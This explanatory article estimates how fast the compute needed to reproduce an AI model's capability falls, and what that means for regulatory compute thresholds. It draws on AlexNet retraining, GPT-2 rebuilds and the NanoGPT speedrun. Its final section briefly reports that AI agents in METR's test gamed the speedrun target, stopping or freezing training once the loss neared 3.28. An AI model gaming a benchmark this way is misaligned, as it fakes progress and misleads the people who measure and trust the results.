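# Estimating the compute needed to reproduce a reference AI model's capability

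## What reproduction cost means and how it would set a threshold

The reproduction cost of an AI model is the least computation with which a developer could train, at a given date, another model of the same capability. It falls over time as researchers find better training methods and prepare better data, so a capability that once required a very large computing cluster can be reproduced on a smaller one a year or two later. Researchers disagree widely about how fast it falls. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the published estimates at between 3× and 60× a year, meaning that after twelve months the computation needed is between a third and a sixtieth of what it was. The error bars on the estimates collected by Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, run from around 1.1× to 300× a year.

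The compute needed to reproduce a model matters to governments because some have set legal thresholds based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. If a regulator wants a threshold to keep covering every model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the threshold must fall as fast as the compute needed to reproduce GPT-4 does.

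### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, performing 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 chips. A real training run would need more, because chips seldom run at much over half their rated speed during training.

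For language models there is a shortcut that needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains the factor of six. To predict one token, the model makes a forward pass, which uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. Training then makes a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, applies the formula to a model with 3.8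 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

The shortcut ignores some operations whose number grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, but these seldom add much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the shortcut and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only the active ones. A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That error is small for a threshold drawn in powers of ten, but if someone infers a yearly rate from two models released three months apart, it compounds to almost a factor of four over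 a full year.

Lawmakers chose training compute for partly practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. It also rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 FLOP about $70 million.

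The main reason, though, is that compute gives an early sign of what a model will be able to do. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that use a model's size, data or training compute to predict its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. Loss falls steadily as compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm. These relationships are only correlations, so Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve proper testing. Capability tests cannot be the first filter because they need a finished model.

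### Reference models and the cost of matching them

All this assumes a fixed state of the art. A developer who cuts compute without changing methods gets a weaker model, but one who waits for better methods may reach the same capability with less compute.

The reproduction cost at any date is the least training compute needed to match the capability of a reference model, such as GPT-4. To track how it changes, an analyst holds that capability fixed and estimates the compute needed to match it at later dates. Nobody observes this minimum directly. If a later model matches GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute, the reproduction cost is at most a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and another developer could perhaps have used less. Similarly, if the reference model used more compute than necessary, part of the measured fall was already possible when it was trained.

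Reproduction cost also excludes a developer's spending on abandoned experiments, staff and inference, the compute that a finished model uses to produce its answers. Excluding inference matters more now that reasoning models work through problems at length before answering. A small model that computes for longer may match a larger one, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Reproduction cost does include post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training on text, although many published compute figures omit it. Post-training used to take a negligible share of compute, but by an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, it took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model of early 2025.

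The fall in reproduction cost is called algorithmic progress, although better data also contributes and may contribute more than better algorithms. When measured on capabilities that some model has already reached, it is catch-up progress. Analysts can observe this directly, as when later models matched GPT-4 with less compute. Frontier progress concerns capabilities that no model has yet reached, and is measured by how much further a developer could get on a given budget with better methods. It is harder to establish because it depends on a comparison with something that never happened, such as training a much larger model with old methods. Researchers express it as effective compute, the amount of compute that the old methods would have needed to do as well.

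The two rates can differ considerably because a developer who is catching up has advantages that the leader lacks. It knows that the goal is attainable, often knows roughly how others attained it, and can learn from their models. A regulator who wants to keep a threshold tied to a fixed capability needs the catch-up rate, while someone forecasting next year's best model needs the rate at the frontier.

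Learning from other models takes two main forms. Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a stronger one. The student may copy the teacher's answers or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, and it can reach a given capability with much less training compute than it would need without the teacher. Synthetic data is a broader term for training data that a model has written or rewritten. A developer might use a model to rewrite messy web pages as clear explanations or to write solutions to mathematics problems.

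Reproduction cost has two versions. Independent reproduction cost is the compute a developer needs without using outputs from a comparable or stronger model. It always applies to the first developer to reach a capability, and to any developer whom the owners of such models successfully block from using their outputs. Assisted reproduction cost is the compute a developer needs when it can use those outputs. It is lower because it excludes the compute someone else used to train the model that produced them.

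Most published figures mix the two. Epoch AI points out that the usual estimates of training compute cover only the smaller model, so an analyst who relies on them counts the teacher's help as a gain in efficiency. The European Commission also excludes the teacher's training, but it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. A threshold under those rules therefore applies to something close to assisted cost. Strict independence is hard to prove in any case, because the public web now contains a lot of model-written text. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data partly because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other data.

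### From a yearly rate to a threshold

If reproduction cost falls by the same proportion every year, it follows the formula for radioactive decay:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

C0 is the reproduction cost at the start, t is the time since then, and h is the halving time. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the halving time is 12 × log 2 / log r months, so a cost that falls 3× a year halves every 7.6 months.

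The table starts with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and lowers it for two years at the rate set by the formula. The last column estimates the cost of a training run that would just reach the lowered threshold, using Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP.

| Fall per year | Halving time | Threshold after two years | Computing bill at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 2.5×10^24 FLOP | $1.8 million |
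| 3× | 7.6 months | 1.1×10^24 FLOP | $780,000 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 10^23 FLOP | $70,000 |
| 16× | 3 months | 3.9×10^22 FLOP | $27,000 |
| 60× | 2 months | 2.8×10^21 FLOP | $1,900 |

The highest and lowest rates in Barnett's range differ by a factor of 20, so the resulting thresholds differ by a factor of 400 after two years and 8,000 after three.

The rate at which the threshold falls determines which models the law covers. The European Commission lists the training compute of eight models, most of them with between one and four billion parameters, which is small by present standards. At 3× a year, the lowered threshold would still lie above all eight. At 10×, it would catch six, with a seventh almost exactly on the line. At 60×, it would catch all eight by a wide margin, including training runs that a university student could pay for. Adopting 60× when the true rate is 3× would overwhelm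 the regulator with harmless models. If the regulator adopted 3× and the true rate were 60×, developers could match the reference model with a four-hundredth of the threshold compute.

The harm from such a mistake depends on what the threshold is for. If crossing it only means notifying an authority and running tests, a threshold that is too low wastes effort. That effort is growing even with a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Barnett has a stricter regime in mind, in which states forbid training above the threshold and monitor every large cluster of chips. Under such a ban, a threshold that is too high could allow the kind of model the ban is meant to prevent. If the threshold keeps falling, it will eventually apply to clusters too small to find, and Barnett expects that control through compute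 would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough for the training.

A regulator also doesn't have to lower the threshold as fast as the compute needed to reproduce the capability falls. Heim and Koessler treat the gain in efficiency as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall, since society can adapt to a capability, and a model that was dangerous in one year may be less dangerous three years later. But setting that limit requires an estimate of how fast efficiency improves.

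A weakness of the formula itself is that it uses one halving time for models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones: the move to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between parameters and training data. If that is right, the compute needed to match a small reference model has fallen more slowly than the compute needed to match a large one, so a rate measured on small models is a poor guide to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

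### Measuring the fall

Researchers have estimated the rate in three ways. In a reproduction run, they train a model with newer methods until it matches an old one, then compare the compute used. In a scaling-law fit, they use results from many models from different years to estimate statistically how much the compute needed to reach a given loss has fallen over time. In benchmark matching, they look for later models that score as well as the reference model on standard tests and see how little compute those models used.

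The methods define equal capability differently. Two models may count as equally capable if they have the same loss, the same score on one benchmark, or the same score on a capability index. An index combines the results of several benchmarks into one number, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does. Loss changes smoothly with compute and is hard to manipulate, but it misses most of what post-training adds. A benchmark is closer to practical use, but a developer can train for it.

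The choice of benchmark can greatly change the estimate. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems on which, according to Erben and colleagues, only models of about 34 billion parameters used to reach 80%. Researchers then fine-tuned a model of 1.3 billion parameters on synthetic data, using about 2% of its original training compute, and its score rose from 45% to 68%. Even a model of 125 million parameters reached 63%. By this benchmark alone, the compute needed for mathematical reasoning had fallen sharply. But small models of this kind seem to lack larger models' ability to reason flexibly across subjects, and an index that covered more subjects would have shown a much smaller fall.

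## AlexNet retrained with later methods

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet classified photographs more accurately than any earlier system, and its success started a wave of interest in neural networks. It was tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.28 million training images. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) was the first systematic study of the compute needed to reproduce a model's capability, and it used AlexNet as the reference model. Hernandez and Brown, both researchers at OpenAI, retrained AlexNet, trained 14 later designs on the same photographs, and counted the operations each design needed to match AlexNet's accuracy.

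### Counting operations up to the target

Hernandez and Brown measured capability by top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Their retrained AlexNet reached 79.1%, which they used as the target. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, but some published results are based on several crops of each test image, and they scored only the central crop.

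The later designs included VGG and GoogLeNet from 2014, several versions of ResNet from 2015, and MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which are small networks meant for phones. Hernandez and Brown used open-source code with its suggested settings for most of them. For EfficientNet (2019), the network's developers supplied the figures.

Training passes through the whole image collection many times, and each pass is an epoch. The compute needed to reach the target is therefore:

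compute = 3 × operations per image × images per epoch × epochs to reach the target

The factor of three covers the forward and backward passes. AlexNet needed 0.77 billion operations per image and 90 epochs, which gives 2.7×10^17 FLOP. EfficientNet needed 0.39 billion operations per image and 4 epochs, which gives 6.0×10^15 FLOP. The count for each later network stops at the first epoch in which it matched AlexNet's accuracy, although most would have reached much higher accuracy with further training.

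OpenAI's earlier *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated AlexNet's training compute at about 5×10^17 FLOP, based on the original two graphics cards running for five to six days at an assumed third of their peak speed. That is nearly double the later count used as the baseline, probably because software for counting operations often treats a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. This would halve every total but leave the ratios between models unchanged.

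Stopping the count early made the results sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The usual schedule holds the rate constant for 30 epochs and then cuts it tenfold. Accuracy jumps at the cut, so many of the networks first matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network they trained except AlexNet. Final accuracy hardly changed, but measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, equal to 16 to 32 months of progress at the study's trend.

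### The 44-fold fall

Six models held the record for the least compute at some point between 2012 and 2019. The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list that accompanied the study.

| Model | Date | Epochs to target | Operations per image | Compute to target | Fall since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 billion | 2.7×10^17 FLOP | 1× |
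| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 billion | 6.1×10^16 FLOP | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 billion | 2.4×10^16 FLOP | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 billion | 1.3×10^16 FLOP | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 billion | 1.1×10^16 FLOP | 25× |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 billion | 6.0×10^15 FLOP | 44× |

A 44-fold reduction in compute is about 5.5 halvings, since 2^5.5 is roughly 45. Over 84 months, that is one halving about every 15 months; Hernandez and Brown give 16. At either rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, well below the factor of 3 at the bottom of Barnett's range for language models.

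Better networks did not always need less compute to reach the old target. VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet-50 both needed more compute than AlexNet to reach 79.1%, and the ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the compute by only a factor of 2.2. An analyst who had picked VGG-11 to represent progress would have concluded that the compute needed to reproduce AlexNet's capability had risen.

The trend also depends on a few models. GoogLeNet held its record for two and a half years, so the same calculation in March 2017 would have given a 4.3-fold fall over 58 months, or a halving time of about 28 months. The baseline matters less, since AlexNet had already reached 78.8% by epoch 62, and stopping there would have made the fall 30-fold but lengthened the halving time only to about 17 months.

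### What the design captures and what it misses

Every network faced the same task and the same test, and the compute figures come from the training runs themselves, not from estimates of how many chips a company used. None of the networks learned from a teacher model. The rules for the public list allow only ImageNet as training data, with no other images or captions, so the 44-fold fall is in the compute needed to reproduce the capability independently.

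Training complete networks also avoids the error of multiplying gains that were measured separately. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gains from individual changes to a small language model multiply to 21.7×, but a model with all the changes achieved only 7.9×.

Using a fixed dataset kept the comparison clean but left out any progress in data. That omission would be serious for language models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text cut the compute needed by 12.0× and the newer recipes cut it by 3.7×, so a comparison with fixed text would have measured only the 3.7× gain.

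Hernandez and Brown also chose their networks in 2020, when they knew which designs had succeeded. That helped them find designs that needed little compute, but they did little to tune them for a target as low as AlexNet's. When they shrank ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, it reached the target with 2.1 times less compute. The minimum compute needed in each year was probably lower than the record they measured, and the 44-fold figure could be too high or too low, depending on how much similar tuning would have improved AlexNet.

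By the end of the period, the AlexNet-level target was far below the accuracy of the best models. ResNet-50 had reached 92.9% in 2015. Hernandez and Brown made a rougher estimate at that level and found that the compute needed fell tenfold, with a halving time of 17 months. They took this as a sign that the rate did not depend much on the target. But the public list gives 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet, which is a 23-fold fall, while printing the factor as 10. With this discrepancy, the estimate is too unreliable to settle whether the rate depends on the target.

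The compute needed fell faster on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the requirement halved every six months. AlphaZero matched its predecessor at Go with an eighth of the compute after about a year, although that was the work of one research group over a short time.

Hernandez and Brown thought they had underestimated progress, because measuring from AlexNet leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. That saving counts as frontier progress, so omitting it is not a problem for a threshold tied to an existing capability.

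### A statistical estimate of nine months

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, approached the same question without training anything. They gathered published results for a hundred or so ImageNet classifiers, at most three from any one paper, and fitted a formula to them:

accuracy ≈ σ(effective compute) × σ(effective data)

effective compute = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(training compute)

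Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. Effective data has the same form as effective compute, with the number of training images in place of operations. The coefficient b measures how much a later date helps, and c measures how much extra compute helps. The fitted values were b = 0.159 and c = 0.154. A year of progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(b/c) = e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, which means the compute needed for the same performance halved roughly every eight months.

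When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to resampled versions of their data, the average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. That is about 2.5× a year, with an interval from 1.4× to 10×. Later models tend to use both more compute and better methods, and the two effects are hard to separate with a hundred data points, so quite different coefficient values fitted the data almost equally well.

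Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons why their halving time of nine months is shorter than 16 months. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which early networks could reach with modest compute. Their own sensitivity test gives this only limited support. For a target of 60% top-1 accuracy, where only the network's best guess counts, the halving time is 7.7 months. AlexNet itself scored about 63%, so an easy target isn't enough to explain the gap between nine months and 16. The target matters a great deal near the frontier, where the estimate drops to 5.4 months at 84% and to less than one month at 88%.

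Their other reason is that old networks retrained in 2020 ran on modern software libraries and so benefited from improvements that the comparison should have counted. This is hard to accept as stated, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library shortens the time a chip takes without changing the number of operations.

A better explanation may be that the two teams compared different things. Hernandez and Brown stopped each run at the target, and their version of AlexNet probably started from better initial parameter values than the 2012 original, which would make the old network look more efficient than it was. Erdil and Besiroglu used complete runs as published, so each run reflected what researchers knew about training that year. They also left out networks designed by automated search, which would exclude EfficientNet, the last point on Hernandez and Brown's trend.

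Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that the results don't conflict statistically, since 16 months lies inside the interval. But an interval that wide would include almost any estimate. A regulator who lowered a 10^25 FLOP threshold for two years would reach 3.5×10^24 FLOP using a 16-month halving time, or 1.6×10^24 using a nine-month one. Using the ends of the interval, the regulator would reach about 5×10^24 or 9×10^22.

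Both numbers are now of historical interest. They describe image classifiers trained on a fixed set of photographs. Later work on language models used the same statistical approach but estimated the rate separately. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of around 10× a year for language models, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

### Repeating the experiment for a regulator

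The study's design is less dated than its numbers, and researchers have since applied it to small language models. Cost would be the first obstacle for a regulator who wanted to use it for a model near 10^25 FLOP. AlexNet took only 2.7×10^17 operations, which one A100 chip at its full rated speed could perform in 14 minutes. Together, the 16 networks used about 6.4 times AlexNet's compute to reach the target. A study with the same proportions and a reference model of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $45 million at Heim and Koessler's price, before any tuning. The regulator would also then have a set of models with the capability that the threshold is meant to control.

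Running the comparison at a small scale would take less compute but could give the wrong rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from 7.9× at an easy target to 29× at a harder one. Careful tuning matters at any scale. The same experiments compared two standard rules for updating a model's parameters. Researchers had long thought the older rule was much worse for transformers, but later work with better settings found only a small gap. A regulator would have to tune the old method as thoroughly as the new one, or the measured fall in compute would partly reflect the difference in tuning. Patel and Han repeated the runs behind their scaling curves at least three times from different random starts, searched for good learning rates, and published error bars. Hernandez and Brown gave a single figure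 without an interval.

The regulator would also need to know the training methods. Hernandez and Brown could download nearly all of theirs, but leading developers now keep their methods and data private, so a public study would measure only what public methods can achieve. A legal power to demand records might be more useful than a budget for chips. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* points out that these measurements are a slice of the learning curves that every experiment produces. A developer could test a model at intervals during training and report the compute at which it first matched the reference model. That figure would be an upper bound, because a large model partway through training seldom reaches an old target with the least possible compute. It could also be far too high for capabilities that appear only after post-training.

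The measurements would have to continue as long as the threshold kept falling. In 2020, OpenAI promised to track the records publicly and invited other researchers to submit new ones. But when an index of software projects copied the list in January 2025, its last change was on 1 June 2020.

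## GPT-2 rebuilt from scratch

OpenAI's list of efficiency records ended in 2020, but volunteers have since built similar lists for language models, with GPT-2 as the reference model. OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-generating model, in 2019, and its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. The volunteers who rebuild it publish their code, training times and dates, so the fall in the compute needed to reproduce it is unusually well documented.

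The best-known result is that the dollar cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years. Much of that fall came from cheaper chips and better use of them. The number of operations, the measure used in legal thresholds, fell roughly 22-fold, or about 1.6× a year.

### The price of matching GPT-2

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who writes small public programs for training language models, has rebuilt GPT-2 several times. His *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) puts the cost of the original training run at about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. His sources are a 2019 Reddit thread and a model card, a short public description of the model.

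Karpathy's first reproductions used llm.c, a training program from 2024. Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024) describes training the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on eight A100 chips. By July 2024, training the full-size model took 24 hours and cost $672 on eight H100s, the A100's successor. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of Karpathy's write-up, adds that he had not evaluated the result comprehensively.

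Karpathy's later program, *nanochat* (2025), uses a stricter test. The target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, an index that combines 22 evaluations of knowledge and reasoning. A public leaderboard lists how long each version takes to beat that score on one eight-H100 machine, which rents for about $24 an hour.

| Date | Training time | Cost | CORE score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 hours (32 TPU v3) | $43,000 | 0.2565 | OpenAI's original |
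| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | 0.2585 | First nanochat record |
| 2 February 2026 | 2.91 hours | $70 | 0.2578 | Less precise arithmetic, slightly larger model |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 hours | $66 | 0.2602 | Larger batches of text per step |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 | 0.2571 | Different training text |

Karpathy then let AI agents tune the program for two days, and the time fell to 1.80 hours, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). The latest record appears to be 1.65 hours, or about $40. The evidence is weak because it comes from *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026), a machine-written log that a user of the program posted in June.

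Karpathy credits the January result to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. One algorithmic change is Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). It adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once and evens out the change so that a few directions do not dominate. Three of every four layers use only the last 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048, which saves operations. The model also has about 150 million extra parameters that it looks up in a table and hardly uses in multiplication. These add almost no compute, so the shortcut C ≈ 6ND would overcount if N included them.

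Changing the training text cut training time more than any other change after January. Less precise arithmetic and larger batches together cut it by 9%, and switching to a collection called ClimbMix cut it by a further 27%. However, the March model's CORE score beat GPT-2's by only 0.0006, and Mintlify, which hosts a guide to the leaderboard, warns that these scores can be noisy.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

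Most of nanochat's improvements came from an older contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in a public code repository called *modded-nanogpt*. Contestants race to train a language model on eight H100s until its loss on held-out text reaches 3.28. The text comes from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. The target is the loss that llm.c's copy of the smallest GPT-2 reached. The model may use only about 124 million parameters for each token, as that GPT-2 does, but contestants may change nearly everything else about the design and training.

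The llm.c copy took 45 minutes in May 2024. The record fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, 31 times faster than the llm.c copy. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, counts 82 records up to April 2026 and puts the speedup at 33-fold. In June 2026, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, from the AI company Recursive, reported the latest record of 77.5 seconds, down from 79.7 seconds.

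Treating the 31-fold speedup as 22 months of progress gives a rate of 6.5× a year, but most of the techniques were not new. METR used an AI coding tool to help classify the first 77 records by where each one's main idea came from. Ideas that contestants took directly from published research or software account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for a factor of 3.0, and ideas the contestants invented for a factor of 1.6. One early record came almost entirely from switching to a newly released library, which made training about 30% faster.

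The fastest possible run in May 2024 would therefore have taken much less than 45 minutes, but nobody had yet combined the existing techniques. Much of the early speedup reflects earlier progress, from research done between 2019 and 2024. From January 2025, when new ideas became more common, METR finds that training time fell 57% over about 15 months, a speedup of roughly 2× a year.

METR estimates that the labour needed for each 1% improvement also rose sharply, from about $200 before January 2025 to about $2,500 afterwards. METR based these figures on interviews with two contributors and on a language model's guesses from the code, and calls them highly uncertain. The total is about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000.

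Hans Gundlach, who co-wrote *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, spreads the speedrun's gain over the full seven years since GPT-2. He treats the llm.c baseline as roughly equivalent to 2019 methods, given the same data, and gets a gain of 1.61× a year in operations. The 6.5× and 1.6× estimates use nearly the same list of records and differ almost entirely in the number of years of research over which they spread the gain. The longer period makes more sense for a regulator, because a threshold has to follow what developers could have done at each date, and a volunteer contest that began in 2024 gives little evidence of when its techniques first became available.

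### Dollars, hours and operations

The speedrun measures wall-clock time, which can fall without any reduction in operations if the program keeps the chips busier or uses less precise numbers. Dollar cost can fall further because chips also get cheaper. These differences explain most of the gap between nanochat's 600× and an annual rate of 1.6×.

The number of operations used to train GPT-2 has to be estimated. Karpathy puts its training text at about 100 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6ND gives 9×10^20 FLOP. *nanochat* reports about 4×10^19 FLOP for its own run, which is 22 times less. The rest of the 600-fold fall in cost, a factor of about 26, comes from a lower price per operation.

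Part of that factor is the price of hardware. In 2019, $8 bought an hour on a TPU v3 device with a rated speed of 420 trillion operations a second. In 2026, $3 bought an hour on an H100, which Nvidia rates at 1,979 trillion. A dollar therefore bought about 13 times as many operations at full speed. The remaining factor of two is utilisation, the share of the rated speed that a run achieves:

600 ≈ 22 (fewer operations) × 13 (cheaper hardware) × 2 (better utilisation)

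Nvidia's figure applies only when the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros, which it can't do in ordinary training. The H100's normal rated speed is about half as high, and using it changes the split to 22 × 6 × 4. The fall in operations stays the same.

Gundlach similarly breaks down the fall in cost between 2019 and the llm.c run of July 2024. He starts from a 2019 cost of $43,000 to $50,000, then divides by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations. Starting from $50,000, that leaves about $1,670. The run actually cost $672, and he attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 to better utilisation and software. He attributes the threefold fall in operations to better training text and fewer passes over it, since llm.c kept close to GPT-2's design.

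GPT-2's own training compute is the least certain number here. OpenAI trained it on about 40 gigabytes of text, or nearly 11 billion tokens, but the number of passes over that text is not public. Epoch AI's database gives 12 passes as the most credible value and about 20 as the average of the possibilities. Gundlach uses 10 and says the true number could be three times higher or lower. He rejects 20 because it would leave no room for better utilisation, but that objection no longer holds at the H100's normal rated speed.

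If GPT-2's compute is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, nanochat used between 7× and 70× fewer operations than GPT-2. Over seven years, that works out to a fairly narrow range of 1.3× to 1.8× a year, but the same error over one year would make the estimate useless.

METR reports two other totals. Parker Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speedup since 2019 on fixed hardware, and Gundlach estimates a cost reduction of about 75×. These appear to measure different things, although METR presents them as differing estimates of the same efficiency gap. Gundlach's figure seems to be the fall in dollar cost up to 2024, including the effect of cheaper chips, because $50,000 divided by llm.c's $672 is close to 75. Whitfill's figure excludes cheaper chips and includes the speedrun.

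| Measure | Period | Includes cheaper chips | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, GPT-2 to nanochat | 2019 to January 2026 | Yes | 600× | 2.5× |
| Dollars, GPT-2 to llm.c (Gundlach) | 2019 to July 2024 | Yes | 75× | 2.2× |
| Time on fixed hardware (Whitfill) | 2019 to 2026 | No | 707× | 2.6× |
| Time on fixed hardware, speedrun only | May 2024 to March 2026 | No | 31× | 6.5× |
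| Operations, GPT-2 to nanochat | 2019 to January 2026 | No | 22× | 1.6× |

Gundlach's own factors come close to Whitfill's total. For the smallest GPT-2, he thinks better text and better use of it saved about 10× before the speedrun began. Multiplying that by 2.25 for utilisation and 31 for the speedrun gives about 700×. The match must be partly luck, because each of the first two factors could easily be wrong by half. Still, it suggests the two researchers agree more than their totals imply. METR also notes that both arrive at 1.6× to 1.7× a year for operations.

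Within the speedrun, wall-clock time has been a good proxy for the number of operations. Gundlach used AI tools to read the logs and estimate the operations behind each record, and found that improvements other than reducing operations account for only about 1.1× of the whole speedup. The llm.c baseline already used the chips efficiently, so contestants had little to gain from improving chip use. By early 2025 they had cut the training text from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, which explains nearly all of the speedup by then.

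That may be changing as the easy savings run out. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account of the records in mid-2025, roughly estimates how many seconds each of 16 changes saved. Changes to the model and its training saved a total of 19 seconds, and engineering changes, such as loading data in the background, saved 9. Engineering thus accounted for about a third of a small gain, which is consistent with Gundlach's 1.1× overall. But if engineering's share of the savings grows, the contest will become a worse measure of training compute.

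A regulator who treats a fall in dollar cost as a fall in FLOP will lower a compute threshold too far. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that the cost of training GPT-2 falls about 2.5× a year. Applied to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that rate would lower it to 1.6×10^24 after two years. At 1.6× a year, the threshold would be 3.9×10^24. Cheaper chips put a given run within reach of more developers, and a regulator may have good reason to care about that, but they do not change the number of operations needed to reproduce the model.

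### Records set by AI agents

The record lists also give some early evidence on whether AI systems will make the compute needed for reproduction fall faster. Four of the speedrun's first 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled program had not been applying one of its settings for months, which human contestants had missed. METR rates none of the four changes as deep, but says they look much like recent human contributions.

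METR then ran its own test, which shows failures as well as successes. Agents based on six models each started from record 78, in March 2026, with up to $10,000 for computing and model use over five days. When METR repeated the measurements, the gains from the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, a gain worth about $3,300 at METR's price for human labour. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, worth about $2,300.

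The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' changes good enough to accept. He rejected the ones that depended on the exact target loss. One agent had stopped training at the first check where the loss reached 3.28, and another had frozen part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of that target. Changes like these shorten the measured time without reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given capability.

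Larger efforts gained somewhat more. Recursive's system took 2.8% off the speedrun record. It also worked on a separate task, training a small nanochat model for five minutes. There it reached the quality of an earlier agent-made solution about 1.3 times faster than the best version found by a group of people and their agents. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports on a track of the contest where only the optimizer and related settings can change. Agents did about 10,000 runs on that track and cut the training steps needed from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve the baseline.

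The search took about 14,000 hours of chip time. A record run on the main track uses eight chips for under 80 seconds, so the search used as much chip time as some 80,000 record runs. Reproduction cost excludes both this search and the human labour. Leaving them out is reasonable for a large model, since many developers can reuse a published improvement, but it means a steady fall in reproduction cost can hide a rapid rise in research spending.

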